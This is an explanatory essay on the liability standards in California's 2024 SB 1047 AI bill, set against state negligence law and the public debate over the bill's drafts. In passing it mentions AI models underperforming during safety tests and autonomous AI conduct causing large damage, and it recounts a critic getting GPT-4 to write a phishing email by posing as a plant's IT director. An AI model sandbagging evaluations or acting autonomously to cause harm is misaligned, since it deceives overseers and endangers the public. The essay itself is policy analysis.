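# "Reasonable assurance" versus "reasonable care": the dispute over liability in California's SB 1047

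## The bill and the negligence law it was measured against

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice co-sponsored it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March 20 version. The bill required developers to write a safety and security protocol (a plan for managing catastrophic risk) and to meet a legal standard of caution about "critical harms" such as mass casualties from certain weapons. The final text covered companies doing business in California that trained a "covered model", one that took more than 10^26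 arithmetic operations costing more than $100 million. It also covered those that spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training) such a model. The March version had no cost threshold and also covered models of similar performance.

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on May 21, 2024. The Assembly amended it and passed it 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the amendments the next day, 30–9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it regulated models by size without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a legislative tracker's log of the bill, lists ten amended versions between the introduced text and the enrolled bill, the final text sent to the governor. The test for developers was worded three different ways across those versions.

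| Period in 2024 | Wording of the test | Printed versions |
|---|---|---|
| February to May | "Reasonably exclude" the possibility of a hazardous capability (an ability to make listed catastrophes significantly easier to cause) | Introduced February 7; amended March 20, April 8, 16 and 30, May 16 |
| June to mid-August | "Reasonable assurance" | Assembly amendments of June and July, the last on July 3 |
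| August 19 to the veto | "Reasonable care" | Amended August 19 and 22; enrolled September 3 |

The Senate's lopsided vote in May was on the first of the bill's three wordings, before "reasonable assurance" or "reasonable care" was added.

People on both sides measured these phrases against ordinary negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care when one had a duty to take it. Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also made this comparison in a limited way, by including section 1714(a) of the Civil Code as the only liability rule in its summary of existing law.

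### Duty, breach, causation and damages

California Civil Code section 1714, which dates from 1872, makes people liable for injuries they cause others through a "want of ordinary care" in their conduct or in managing their property. Judges use "ordinary care", "due care" and "reasonable care" interchangeably.

Lawyers usually divide a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and damages, and the plaintiff has to establish all four. Under the state's official jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent, whether the plaintiff was harmed, and whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing that harm. The instruction omits duty because it is a question of law for the judge. A judge who finds no duty can end a case before any jury hears it.

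The default rule on duty is generous to plaintiffs, since it requires everyone to use reasonable care in their own activities. But as Justice Kruger (2021) explained for the California Supreme Court in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, the duty applies to people who create a risk, so someone who comes upon a stranger drowning generally has no legal duty to help.

Breach is a failure to meet the standard of care. Causation links that failure to the injury. It has a factual part, which is whether the injury would have happened without the breach, and a legal part, often called proximate cause, which depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable. Damages are the losses for which a court can award money, and carelessness that harms no one does not support a negligence claim.

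The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of AB 316, a later bill on AI and civil liability, illustrates negligence with an invented company, XYZ Corp., that sells navigation software for autonomous vehicles. To save money, XYZ skips several recommended safety protocols and does not adequately test how the software handles construction zones. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates, and severely injures a pedestrian. XYZ owed a duty to its customers and the general public, and it breached that duty because a reasonable software company would have tested for road closures. The collision would not have happened but for the defective software, and closures are common enough that the company should have foreseen the danger. The pedestrian's damages are medical bills, lost wages, and pain and suffering.

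This example is easy because the hazard was familiar, the defendant's own software steered the car, and the victim suffered a bodily injury. The case would be harder if any of those facts were missing, and the doctrines below are meant to resolve those difficulties.

Judges and juries consider foreseeability for different purposes. To decide whether a duty exists, a judge asks whether a category of careless conduct is likely enough to cause a kind of harm to justify liability. Jurors look at the particular defendant, and may consider how foreseeable the injury was in deciding both whether the conduct was negligent and whether the negligence was the legal cause. A jury can therefore find that a defendant was not negligent even if the harm was foreseeable enough for a duty to exist.

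### How "reasonable" weighs cost against risk

Another official jury instruction, reproduced by the law firm Nakase Wade as *401. Basic Standard of Care*, tells jurors to compare the defendant with a reasonably careful person in the same situation. Most cases have no more exact standard. The Judicial Council of California quotes a Court of Appeal decision in its notes to the basic negligence instruction to explain why: "What would be ordinary care in one case might be negligence in another."

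Negligence cases differ mostly in the danger and the cost of reducing it. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1001. Basic Duty of Care* (2025), on owners and occupiers of property, lets jurors consider where the property is and how likely it was that someone would enter as the plaintiff did. An instruction reproduced in Forms Workflow's *California Jury Instructions* demands more of electricity companies, which must be "very careful" with power lines wherever harm is reasonably probable. The standard is still reasonable care, because a reasonable person takes more care when the danger is greater.

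Judge Learned Hand put the comparison into algebra in a federal case of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the size of the loss. Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

B < P × L.

The comparison works only if P is the part of the risk that the precaution would remove. Suppose a storage tank has a 1% chance each year of a rupture that would do $50 million of damage. A relief valve costing $200,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.4%. That reduction of 0.6 percentage points lowers the expected loss by $300,000 a year, so a reasonable owner installs the valve. If the valve cut the chance only to 0.8%, it would save $100,000 a year, and the owner could reasonably do without it.

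A larger potential harm raises the standard of care even when the probability stays low. If the same rupture would do $5 billion of damage, reducing its probability from 1% to 0.4% would be worth $30 million a year. Reasonable care still leaves some risk, and an owner who has installed the good valve and overlooked no other worthwhile precaution is not negligent if the tank ruptures anyway.

The basic jury instruction does not include this formula, and few jurors could fill in the numbers. It is best understood as a description of what a careful person does roughly and by judgment. It is a poor guide when nobody has a defensible estimate of P, but a jury would still have to decide whether the precautions were reasonable given what the defendant knew or should have known.

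Strict liability is liability for harm caused, however much care was taken. The tank's owner would pay for the rupture with or without the valve. An owner who calculates correctly would buy the valve under either rule, because spending $200,000 saves $300,000 in expected payments. But compared with negligence, strict liability shifts the remaining 0.4% risk of rupture, an expected loss of $200,000 a year, from the neighbors to the owner. An activity that is barely profitable under negligence might therefore lose money under strict liability.

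California applies strict liability to some product claims, but the plaintiff must still prove causation. In *Modisette v. Apple Inc.* (2018), a family sued Apple after a driver using FaceTime, its video-calling app, crashed into their car on a Texas highway and killed one of their daughters. The California Court of Appeal rejected the strict products liability claim for lack of proximate cause.

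### When someone else does the harm

The court rejected the Modisettes' negligence claim for a different reason, holding that Apple owed them no duty of care. It based this holding on a list of considerations that California courts have applied since 1968.

The list comes from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). James Rowland, a guest in Nancy Christian's apartment, severed tendons and a nerve in his hand when the cracked porcelain handle of a bathroom faucet broke. Christian had known about the crack and had not warned him. Under the older rules, a social guest took the premises as he found them. Justice Peters's opinion stopped classifying visitors as trespassers, licensees or invitees and returned to section 1714. Courts were to presume a duty of care and, where the Legislature had not provided an exception, to make one only when public policy clearly supported it.

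The major considerations are these:

- how foreseeable the harm to the plaintiff was, and how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury;
- how closely the defendant's conduct connects to that injury;
- how much moral blame the conduct deserves;
- whether a duty would help prevent future harm;
- what burden a duty would put on the defendant, and with what consequences for the community;
- whether insurance against the risk is available, how common it is and what it costs.

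Two of these factors decided *Modisette*. The court found the connection between the injuries and Apple's design, which lacked a feature to lock out drivers, too tenuous, and the burden of a duty on Apple and the community too great. A plaintiff cannot overcome such objections by showing foreseeability alone. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks, Inc* in 2023, Justice Corrigan accepted that an employer's carelessness could foreseeably lead a worker to infect their household with COVID-19, but refused to recognize a duty to the household because the burden would be "intolerable". In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* in August 2026, Justice Groban used the same factors to reject a duty on a drug maker over its delay in selling an allegedly safer drug. He assumed only for the sake of argument that manufacturers may owe a general duty of care beyond selling products free of defects.

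*Rowland* concerned an injury caused by the defendant's own faucet. California courts had disagreed for decades about how to use the *Rowland* factors when a third person caused the injury. Some treated the factors as an independent source of duty, while others also required a "special relationship" between the defendant and either the victim or the wrongdoer. *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* settled the disagreement. Three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued the sport's governing body and the United States Olympic Committee for failing to protect them. The court, in an opinion by Justice Kruger, held that a court must first find a special relationship, or some other basis for a duty to protect, and only then ask whether the *Rowland* factors justify limiting that duty. A special relationship with the victim gives the victim a right to expect protection, as a guest may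 expect it from an innkeeper. A special relationship with the wrongdoer involves an ability to control what that person does.

Kruger added in a footnote that the rule against duties to protect does not excuse a defendant whose own conduct increased the risk to the plaintiff. A company with neither kind of relationship therefore still owes ordinary reasonable care if it increased the risk, unless the *Rowland* factors justify an exception. Kruger also noted there that the Legislature can impose a duty to protect by statute.

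Much therefore depends on how a court describes the defendant's role. Someone who watches a mugging has no duty to step in, but someone who hands the mugger a weapon has made the victim's position worse. The maker of a useful product that a stranger misuses falls between these two cases, and the general rule gives no quick answer. The California Legislature has addressed this directly for one industry. Section 1714 now provides that designing, distributing or marketing firearms and ammunition is not exempt from the duty of ordinary care. This provision keeps the question of care open in firearms cases, but it does not make a gun maker liable for every shooting.

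### Losses without injury or property damage

The presumption of duty in section 1714 is strongest for bodily injury and physical damage to property, and much weaker for purely financial losses. The leading case on such losses arose from a leak that began in October 2015 at a natural gas storage facility outside Los Angeles. The leak lasted four months, released about 100,000 tons of gas, and led some 15,000 people to relocate. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company for the lost income. None of the named plaintiffs alleged personal injury or property damage.

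The plaintiffs lost in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, where Justice Cuéllar (2019) held that the company had no duty in negligence to guard against "purely economic losses", meaning financial losses that do not arise from injury to a person or physical injury to property. Financial loss that follows from a physical injury remains recoverable. For example, a driver who carelessly causes a crash on a bridge pays for the wrecked cars and the injured passengers, but not for the losses of every business whose customers were stuck behind the crash.

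The court's main concern was how to limit liability. The plaintiffs proposed to represent businesses within five miles of the leak, and Cuéllar could see no good reason to compensate a shop 4.9 miles away but not one at 5.1 miles, or to exclude the suppliers and employees of either. Unlimited liability might also discourage useful activity. Insurance was another reason against liability, because a business can estimate and insure its own lost income far more easily than a defendant can insure against the lost income of a whole region. Courts in other states had mostly agreed, with New Jersey the clear exception.

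There is an exception for a "special relationship", a phrase that means something different here than in *Brown*. The exception applies when a transaction was meant to benefit the plaintiff and the defendant harmed the plaintiff by carrying it out carelessly. For instance, an intended heir can recover from a notary who botches a will. In a footnote that bears on software, Cuéllar expressed no view on whether the same difficulties of drawing lines persist "in cyberspace", and cited a Pennsylvania case about a data breach.

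### Breaking a statute as evidence of negligence

So far the standard has been whatever a careful person would do. Sometimes a legislature has already specified part of the answer, and a plaintiff can then use a violation to help prove negligence. Lawyers call this negligence per se. The California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 669* sets four conditions for presuming a failure to use due care:

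1. The defendant broke a statute, a local ordinance or a public body's regulation.
2. Breaking it was the proximate cause of a death, a personal injury or damage to property.
3. The event was of the kind that the rule was designed to prevent.
4. The victim belonged to the class of people whom the rule was meant to protect.

The third condition narrows the presumption more than it may seem to. Suppose a shop blocks its emergency exit with boxes, violating a fire code meant to keep people from being trapped in a fire. A customer trapped inside during a fire can invoke the presumption. A customer who trips over the boxes on an ordinary day probably cannot, although she may still persuade a jury that leaving them there was careless.

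A defendant can rebut the presumption by proving that he did what a person of ordinary prudence might reasonably have been expected to do in similar circumstances. According to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se*, the party claiming the excuse must prove it, and courts accept an attempt to comply as an excuse only in special cases. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*, obeying the law does not by itself prove due care, since a careful person may sometimes need to do more than a statute requires.

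Proof that a defendant violated a statute helps a negligence claim more when the statute sets a specific standard. A speed limit is a specific number, so a driver who exceeded it starts at a disadvantage. A statute that requires reasonable care adds little to the duty already in section 1714, because the plaintiff must prove carelessness to prove the violation.

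## February to May 2024: ruling out a "hazardous capability"

SB 1047, as Wiener introduced it on February 7, based a developer's duties on what its model might be able to do, not on a standard of care. Before training a covered model, a developer had to consider whether it could rule out the possibility that the model would help cause a catastrophe. If it could, the developer made a "positive safety determination" and was exempt from most of the bill's requirements. Otherwise, it had to take a long list of precautions.

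### The positive safety determination

To make the determination, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or "may come close to possessing" one. The developer also had to leave a "reasonable margin for safety" and allow for changes people might make after training, such as training the model further, connecting it to other software or removing its safeguards.

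A hazardous capability was the ability to be used to enable any of four kinds of harm:

1. mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
3. at least $500 million of damage by an AI model acting autonomously, in ways that would violate the Penal Code if a human did the same;
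4. other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The ability counted only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The comparison was with having no covered model at all, rather than with lacking this particular one. If two companies released covered models that were equally good at finding flaws in a power grid's software, neither could defend itself by saying that an attacker would have used the other's model. But the definition might eventually apply to harmless models, because once most offices and laboratories rely on covered models, almost any complicated project, including a criminal one, is harder without them. Amendments in June reworded the definition.

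An ability also counted if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out.

Developers behind the frontier had an easier route. They could make the determination if the new model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks (standard performance tests) than a model that already had a determination. They could also compare it with a model too small for the bill to cover, if that model "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. By either route, the developer had to incorporate all "covered guidance", a broad category that ran from federal guidance to safety practices that academic and nonprofit experts generally recognized. It then had to send the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the bill would create, a certification under penalty of perjury that gave the basis for its conclusion.

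A developer could not rely on an unreasonable determination, meaning one that was wrong because the developer had ignored "reasonably foreseeable" risks or weaknesses in its testing. The bill treated a risk as foreseeable if, by the time the developer released the model, it had been identified by other developers of comparable models, the federal AI Safety Institute, the Frontier Model Division, or standards or testing organizations that either government body cited.

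In an ordinary negligence case, jurors decide what a careful person should have foreseen. The bill's rule was more lenient in one respect, since a danger that nobody had noticed would probably not count against the developer. But it was stricter in that a risk could count against the developer even if only a competitor had found it, in private tests it never published. Because the cutoff was the model's release, a discovery during training could also invalidate a determination that had been sound when the developer signed it.

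### Training and releasing a model without one

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but first it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut down every copy in its control. It also had to implement all covered guidance, write and follow a safety and security protocol, give the Frontier Model Division a copy, and review the protocol every year.

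The phrase "reasonable assurance", which became the bill's main standard in June, was already in this part of the February text. The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms if it did. The protocol also had to describe tests good enough to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

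The developer could not start training if, after all these precautions, there remained "an unreasonable risk" that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

After training, the developer tested the model and had a second chance to make the determination. If it still could not make it, the developer could release the model with "reasonable safeguards and requirements" to prevent people from using it, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm. It could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of such use remained. A senior executive had to certify compliance each year, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

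The Attorney General would enforce these requirements in civil court. A company that had spent $200 million on a model, not counting labor, would face a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. A court could also order the company to delete the model in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### Ball's reading of the February text

Dean Ball, a policy analyst with a technology newsletter, was the bill's best-known early critic. He wrote *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024) after reading the introduced text the week it appeared. He cautioned that he was not a lawyer and might "err on legal nuances", and that he was assuming open-source AI was good for both innovation and safety.

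He mainly objected that the bill imposed the precautionary principle, the idea that people should show an activity is safe before they engage in it. The bill applied this principle before a developer had trained the model, let alone distributed it. He also pointed out that the harms on the bill's list were already illegal and that governments already spent heavily on preventing them.

Ball then considered how a developer might "reasonably exclude" a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The answer would depend on how well every piece of infrastructure was defended, which the developer could not know. To illustrate, he had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, help with a phishing attack. He posed, in broken English, as the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant who needed all employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote a polished email. A real attacker would only have had to add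 a malicious link and fake the director's address. GPT-4 had no way to tell that the request was dishonest, and Ball noted that it had been rigorously tested by the standards of the day.

He made the same point about computers. Every cybercrime requires a computer, and Apple cannot guarantee that nobody will use a MacBook to cause substantial harm, especially a MacBook it has not built yet.

Timing made the problem worse. Ball wrote that before training a model, developers could forecast its benchmark scores fairly well but not each specific thing it would be able to do, because models often show "emergent capabilities" that nobody predicted.

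Ball thought the bill would harm open models most. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can modify the model and disable its safety features. The developer would have to account for all those modifications in advance. If it could not make the determination, it would have to prevent misuse of copies it no longer controlled. Ball concluded that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Because the bill also covered smaller models that performed as well as the largest ones, he expected it to apply to startups as training became cheaper.

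Finally, Ball wrote that, because of the oath, a developer who was wrong about a model's safety "would be guilty of a felony", even if that person had no part in the harmful incident.

### Mowshowitz's replies

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed surveys of AI news, went through the same February text clause by clause in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024) and concluded that either he or Ball must be "extremely mistaken about what this bill says". He described the determination as an "escape clause". A developer that could not show before training that its model was safe could train it anyway, keep it secure, and try again to show it was safe afterwards. He did not see this as the precautionary principle. He also thought Ball was attacking a standard nobody had proposed, under which a product could never be used to do harm. He argued that the bill would not let less capable models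 qualify so easily through benchmarks if it required proof that they were harmless.

Ball's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024), published about a week after his first article, quoted the list of precautions, which opens with "Before initiating training". The text supports Ball that these duties came before training, and Mowshowitz was wrong to suggest that a developer without a determination had nothing to do until later. He also overlooked the ban on training when an unreasonable risk remained. But he was right about the larger point, because a developer that failed to make the determination could usually go ahead.

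Ball and Mowshowitz agreed more than their tone suggests about what developers could know. Mowshowitz wrote that if a model was worth training, its developer probably could not know in advance that it was safe. But he drew the opposite conclusion to Ball's, and worried that the bill was too easy to evade. A developer using the benchmark route might deliberately hold down its scores, or an earlier developer might have inflated the scores used for comparison. The model might underperform during tests, the forecast might be wrong, or the benchmarks might not measure what mattered.

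They also disagreed about how to read a statute. Mowshowitz complained that critics wrongly assumed officials would enforce every law to the letter. Ball replied that he knew no other practical way to analyze a bill, especially one with little case law behind it. If enforcement depends on discretion, he added, the important question is who exercises it, and companies pay for years of litigation before a court settles the meaning. This is a fair answer, but Ball's own literal reading was incomplete. When he listed the conditions for releasing a model without a determination, he quoted the duty to "prevent an individual from being able to use the hazardous capabilities" but left out the words introducing it, which required only "reasonable safeguards and requirements" to that end.

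Mowshowitz objected that no existing open model was good enough for the bill to cover. Ball was concerned about future models, and conceded that he should have written "new open-source foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that others build on.

Mowshowitz returned to the bill in May, when opposition to it had grown much louder, this time reading an April version. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* (2024), he pointed out that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so it did not forbid publishing a model's weights. He also conceded two drafting faults.

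One fault was in the definition of a derivative model, which set no limit on extra training. Someone could take a weak open model, train it into a far stronger one, and leave the original developer responsible for the result. Mowshowitz proposed treating a model as new once the extra training exceeded 25% of the original computation or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. This fault supports Ball's worry about open models better than his own examples did. A developer had to allow for modifications after training, and no developer can reasonably exclude what a stranger might achieve by spending more on a model than it cost to create.

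The other fault was the comparison with having no covered model. As these models spread, he wrote, they might make nearly every complex task substantially easier. He suggested that the baseline instead be what people could do with covered models already established as safe.

### What legislators were told in April

The Senate Judiciary Committee took up the dispute about timing in its analysis of the March 20 version, prepared for a hearing on April 2. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had argued that the bill created a "perpetual catch-22" because developers needed to train a model to test it, but could not train it without first making a determination that depended on tests.

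The committee's staff rejected this. The bill required developers only to "determine whether" they could make a positive safety determination, not to make one, which the staff expected most developers would be unable to do before training. They told legislators that training could continue under the bill's protections, and that a developer that used reasonable safeguards could also release a model without a determination.

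They took the complaint about vagueness more seriously. They wrote that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law but appeared in so many of the bill's definitions that companies might struggle to interpret them. They also called the duty to follow all covered guidance "arguably overly vague." Wiener promised to keep working on the language.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, backed the bill but called the definition's $500 million threshold "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in early testing. It wanted developers to address any ability to help attack critical infrastructure, whatever the likely damage. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made the opposite complaint, that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones".

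### Did "reasonably exclude" require a guarantee?

Ball repeated his criticism in April in an email that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). He wrote that developers would have to "guarantee", under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if the law had required them to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. He also said the bill covered autonomous crimes causing "tens of millions in damage", but the threshold was $500 million.

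"Guarantee" is too strong, because the bill required the developer to exclude the possibility only "reasonably". It also explained what made a determination unreasonable, which would have been unnecessary if the standard had been certainty, since any determination that turned out to be wrong would have failed. *California Proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Foley, paraphrased the test more accurately as a "reasonable belief" that the model lacked a hazardous capability.

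The Apple analogy also fails because the bill concerned only catastrophic harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model, whereas in the analogy Apple would have had to promise that nobody would ever commit a serious crime with a computer.

Ball's phishing email shows how much this narrowed the test. In April he asked whether using GPT-4 to write such an email against a wastewater plant would count, and answered "quite possibly so". But the attack would have to be capable of doing $500 million of damage, and the model would have to make that significantly easier. Anyone who writes good English can compose a message about resetting passwords. Ball also doubted that GPT-4 was large enough for the bill to cover. If it was not, his demonstration showed that an attacker could get the email without a covered model. A new model would then not have a hazardous capability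 just because it could write the same email, though it might if it could break into the plant's control systems by itself.

Still, "reasonably exclude" was a harder test than reasonable care, which allows for the cost of precautions. A developer seeking the determination could not argue that further safety work would cost more than it was worth, or that the model would do far more good than harm. The evidence had to rule out the capability, with a margin for error and after allowing for other people's modifications. Ball was right that few developers could meet this test for a frontier model before training it, and the committee's staff thought so too.

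However, failing the test was not a violation, and Ball's reading was most seriously wrong on this point. A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability took on duties phrased in terms of "reasonable safeguards" and "unreasonable risk", which are much closer to a negligence standard. Those duties would have been the ones that mattered for most frontier developers.

Wiener's office had described the bill in the language of negligence from the first day. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called for companies to take "reasonable care" to keep their models from causing serious harm, and said the Attorney General could hold a developer accountable if its "negligence" posed an imminent threat. Neither term appeared in the introduced text, so the press release and the bill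 could give readers quite different ideas of the standard.

### Was an honest mistake perjury?

In his February rebuttal, Ball wrote that any developer who claimed a model was safe, and was incorrect, "risks four years in jail". Four years is the longest of the three prison terms for perjury in the edition of the Penal Code on Justia. But under the state's official jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false and intended to certify falsely. A defendant who believed the statement is not guilty "even if the defendant's belief was mistaken".

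Ball acknowledged this difficulty in the same paragraph, asking how an uncertain claim about the future could be "knowingly false" and allowing that the provision might not stand. He still chose to interpret the bill "as written". But the bill left the definition of perjury unchanged and applied it to a new document, so reading the bill as written also requires reading the perjury statute.

Mowshowitz argued in May that the statute requires a person to know that the statement is false. He added that California had seen only a handful of prosecutions in 2022, although the rarity of prosecutions does not determine what the law allows. His summary also omitted section 125 of the Penal Code, under which stating something without qualification when one does not know whether it is true is equivalent to stating what one knows to be false.

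This rule could matter to someone signing a certificate about a model that did not yet exist. If an executive swore that "this model will have no hazardous capability", a prosecutor might invoke section 125, because she could not know that. Her sincere belief would still help her, since a good-faith belief negates the necessary intent according to the notes to the jury instruction. She would be safer swearing that the company had concluded, from certain forecasts and the tests of an earlier model, that it could reasonably exclude such a capability. That statement would be true if the company had reached the conclusion on those grounds. It would also be closer to what the bill required, since the certification had to specify the basis for the determination. The real risk was to people who misrepresented their tests or certified a conclusion they did not hold.

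In February, the bill applied the penalty of perjury only to the determination made before training. The committee's staff suggested making the certifications more consistent, and the April 16 version extended the penalty to the certification after training and the annual certification of compliance. The same amendments renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it clearly optional by saying that a developer "may", rather than "shall", determine whether its model qualified.

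Civil liability for a mistake was a separate problem, and the bill's text on it changed after Ball's first article. Under a clause added in the March 20 version, a developer that made the determination wrongly but in good faith would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The committee's staff noticed that this clause was hard to reconcile with the rule against relying on unreasonable determinations. By April 16 the bill provided that a determination resulting from a properly reported good-faith error was not unreasonable.

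The protection had gaps. A developer that discovered an error a year after training was too late to report it under the clause. The clause also appeared in the provisions on determinations made before training, which the staff expected to be rare. A developer that made a reasonable mistake after training had to rely on the implication that its other duties remained in force only if its determination was unreasonable.

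Even so, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argued in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that the bill treated mistakes too leniently. He read the version that followed the April committee votes as excusing any developer that relied in good faith on a reasonable but wrong conclusion. He thought this put too much weight on judging whether the companies' conclusions were reasonable, when nobody knew how to make these systems reliably safe. He wanted strict liability instead, to push developers to keep finding better safety practices.

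## June and July 2024: "reasonable assurance" and how critics read it

The Assembly amended SB 1047 on June 5, June 20 and July 3, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). All three texts contained the phrase "reasonable assurance", but its role changed. On June 5 it became the test for the limited duty exemption, which developers could claim for models shown to lack hazardous capabilities. The June 20 amendment removed the exemption, and from then on the phrase set the standard only for a developer's safety and security protocol. Some critics were still arguing against the exemption in August.

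### The June 5 rewording

| Provision | Text of May 16 | Text of June 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the exemption | The developer can "reasonably exclude the possibility" | The developer can "provide reasonable assurance" |
| What the test is about | That the model has a hazardous capability or "may come close" to one | That the model does not have one and "will not come close" to one |
| Baseline for a hazardous capability | The harm is significantly harder to cause without a covered model | The harm is significantly harder to cause without a covered model that does not qualify for the exemption |
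| Autonomous conduct | Would violate the Penal Code if a human did it | Would violate it if a human "with the necessary mental state" did it, and causes bodily harm, theft or harm to property |
| Modified copies | The original developer's responsibility, however much others train them | A separate model once fine-tuning exceeds 25% of the original computation |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million |

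The protocol clause had used "reasonable assurance" since February, and the amendment applied the same test to the exemption. It also added that the phrase "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz recommended reading that line in a "properly exasperated tone". He thought the bill now plainly used the standard "as understood in other law", and that the addition confirmed what the phrase had already meant.

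Read literally, though, the old wording was harder to satisfy. It required a developer to exclude the possibility that a model "may" come close to a hazardous capability, while the new wording required only a reasonable degree of assurance. Both wordings concerned what the model could do rather than what the developer had done.

The new baseline fixed a fault that Mowshowitz had conceded in May. The old wording compared a new model with having no covered model at all. If an exempt model already wrote convincing phishing emails, a new model that wrote equally good ones could still count as having a hazardous capability. The June 5 text compared the new model with what people could do using exempt models.

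This made the definitions circular. A model qualified for the exemption if it lacked hazardous capabilities, and which capabilities counted as hazardous depended on which models qualified. A court could have resolved this by starting with models too small for the bill to cover and working upward. But then only the required "margin for safety" would have kept a series of models from qualifying in turn, each making an attack only slightly easier than the last exempt one, even if the tenth made the attack far easier than the first.

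Most serious crimes require intent or recklessness, and the May text left unclear whether to imagine the hypothetical human as having either. The June 5 text specified that the human had the mental state the crime requires. The clause therefore did not require proof that a model intended harm, though it is easy to misread that way. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article worried that the change could greatly expand the clause, since almost any act is a crime if done with the wrong intent. The requirement of bodily harm, theft or harm to property limited that risk, as did the $500 million threshold.

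Mowshowitz welcomed the 25% rule, which closely followed his own proposal, but thought the cost threshold severely weakened the bill. He expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million within the year, after which the bill would not cover increasingly large models.

### The Assembly removes the exemption

The exemption lasted 15 more days. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing it in an analysis for a June 18 hearing, and the next version of the bill, which appeared on June 20, dropped it.

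The Assembly committee's staff quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's "catch-22" argument, which Senate staff had rejected in April. The argument was even weaker by June, because the exemption was now clearly optional. But the Assembly staff agreed that it made no sense to assess a model before it existed. They added that the whole bill assumed models above a certain size were risky, so it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset".

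The Chamber won the argument, but the resulting change made the bill stricter in one respect. As the bill stood on June 5, a company whose new model was well behind the frontier could have claimed the exemption by pointing to lower benchmark scores, but under the June 20 text it had the same duties as everyone else.

The same amendments removed the term "hazardous capability". The bill had defined "critical harm" by reference to the harms listed under "hazardous capability", and the staff preferred a single term. They also disliked the comparison with what people could do without the model. Under that test, they said, the bill might not cover a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because its maker could as easily have used a knife. The amendments instead excluded harms enabled by information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". The staff admitted that this was imperfect, since the public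 information might itself have come from another advanced AI. The amendments also added mass casualties to the cyberattack and autonomous-conduct categories, and limited the latter to conduct that would be a serious or violent felony.

The bill now used "reasonable assurance" in two requirements. Before training a model, a developer had to adopt a protocol that provided reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model, or a derivative, posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". The protocol also had to identify tests sufficient to provide that assurance.

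This standard was easier to meet than the exemption's test, because a developer could now meet it even if its model had a dangerous ability. A model might contain detailed knowledge of pathogens and still pose no unreasonable risk if its developer screened users and blocked dangerous requests. But a developer whose protocol fell short would violate the bill rather than just lose an exemption. After June 20, the bill required every developer of a covered model to meet the standard.

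The amendments eased some of the surrounding duties. Developers had to "consider" official guidance, whereas earlier texts had required them to implement all of it. A duty to take "other reasonable measures" against unreasonable risks replaced the ban on training while such a risk remained. But the amendments strengthened the ban on release. The June 5 text had required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The staff, citing a dictionary, worried that "refrain" might only mean trying not to release it, and the new text used "shall not" instead.

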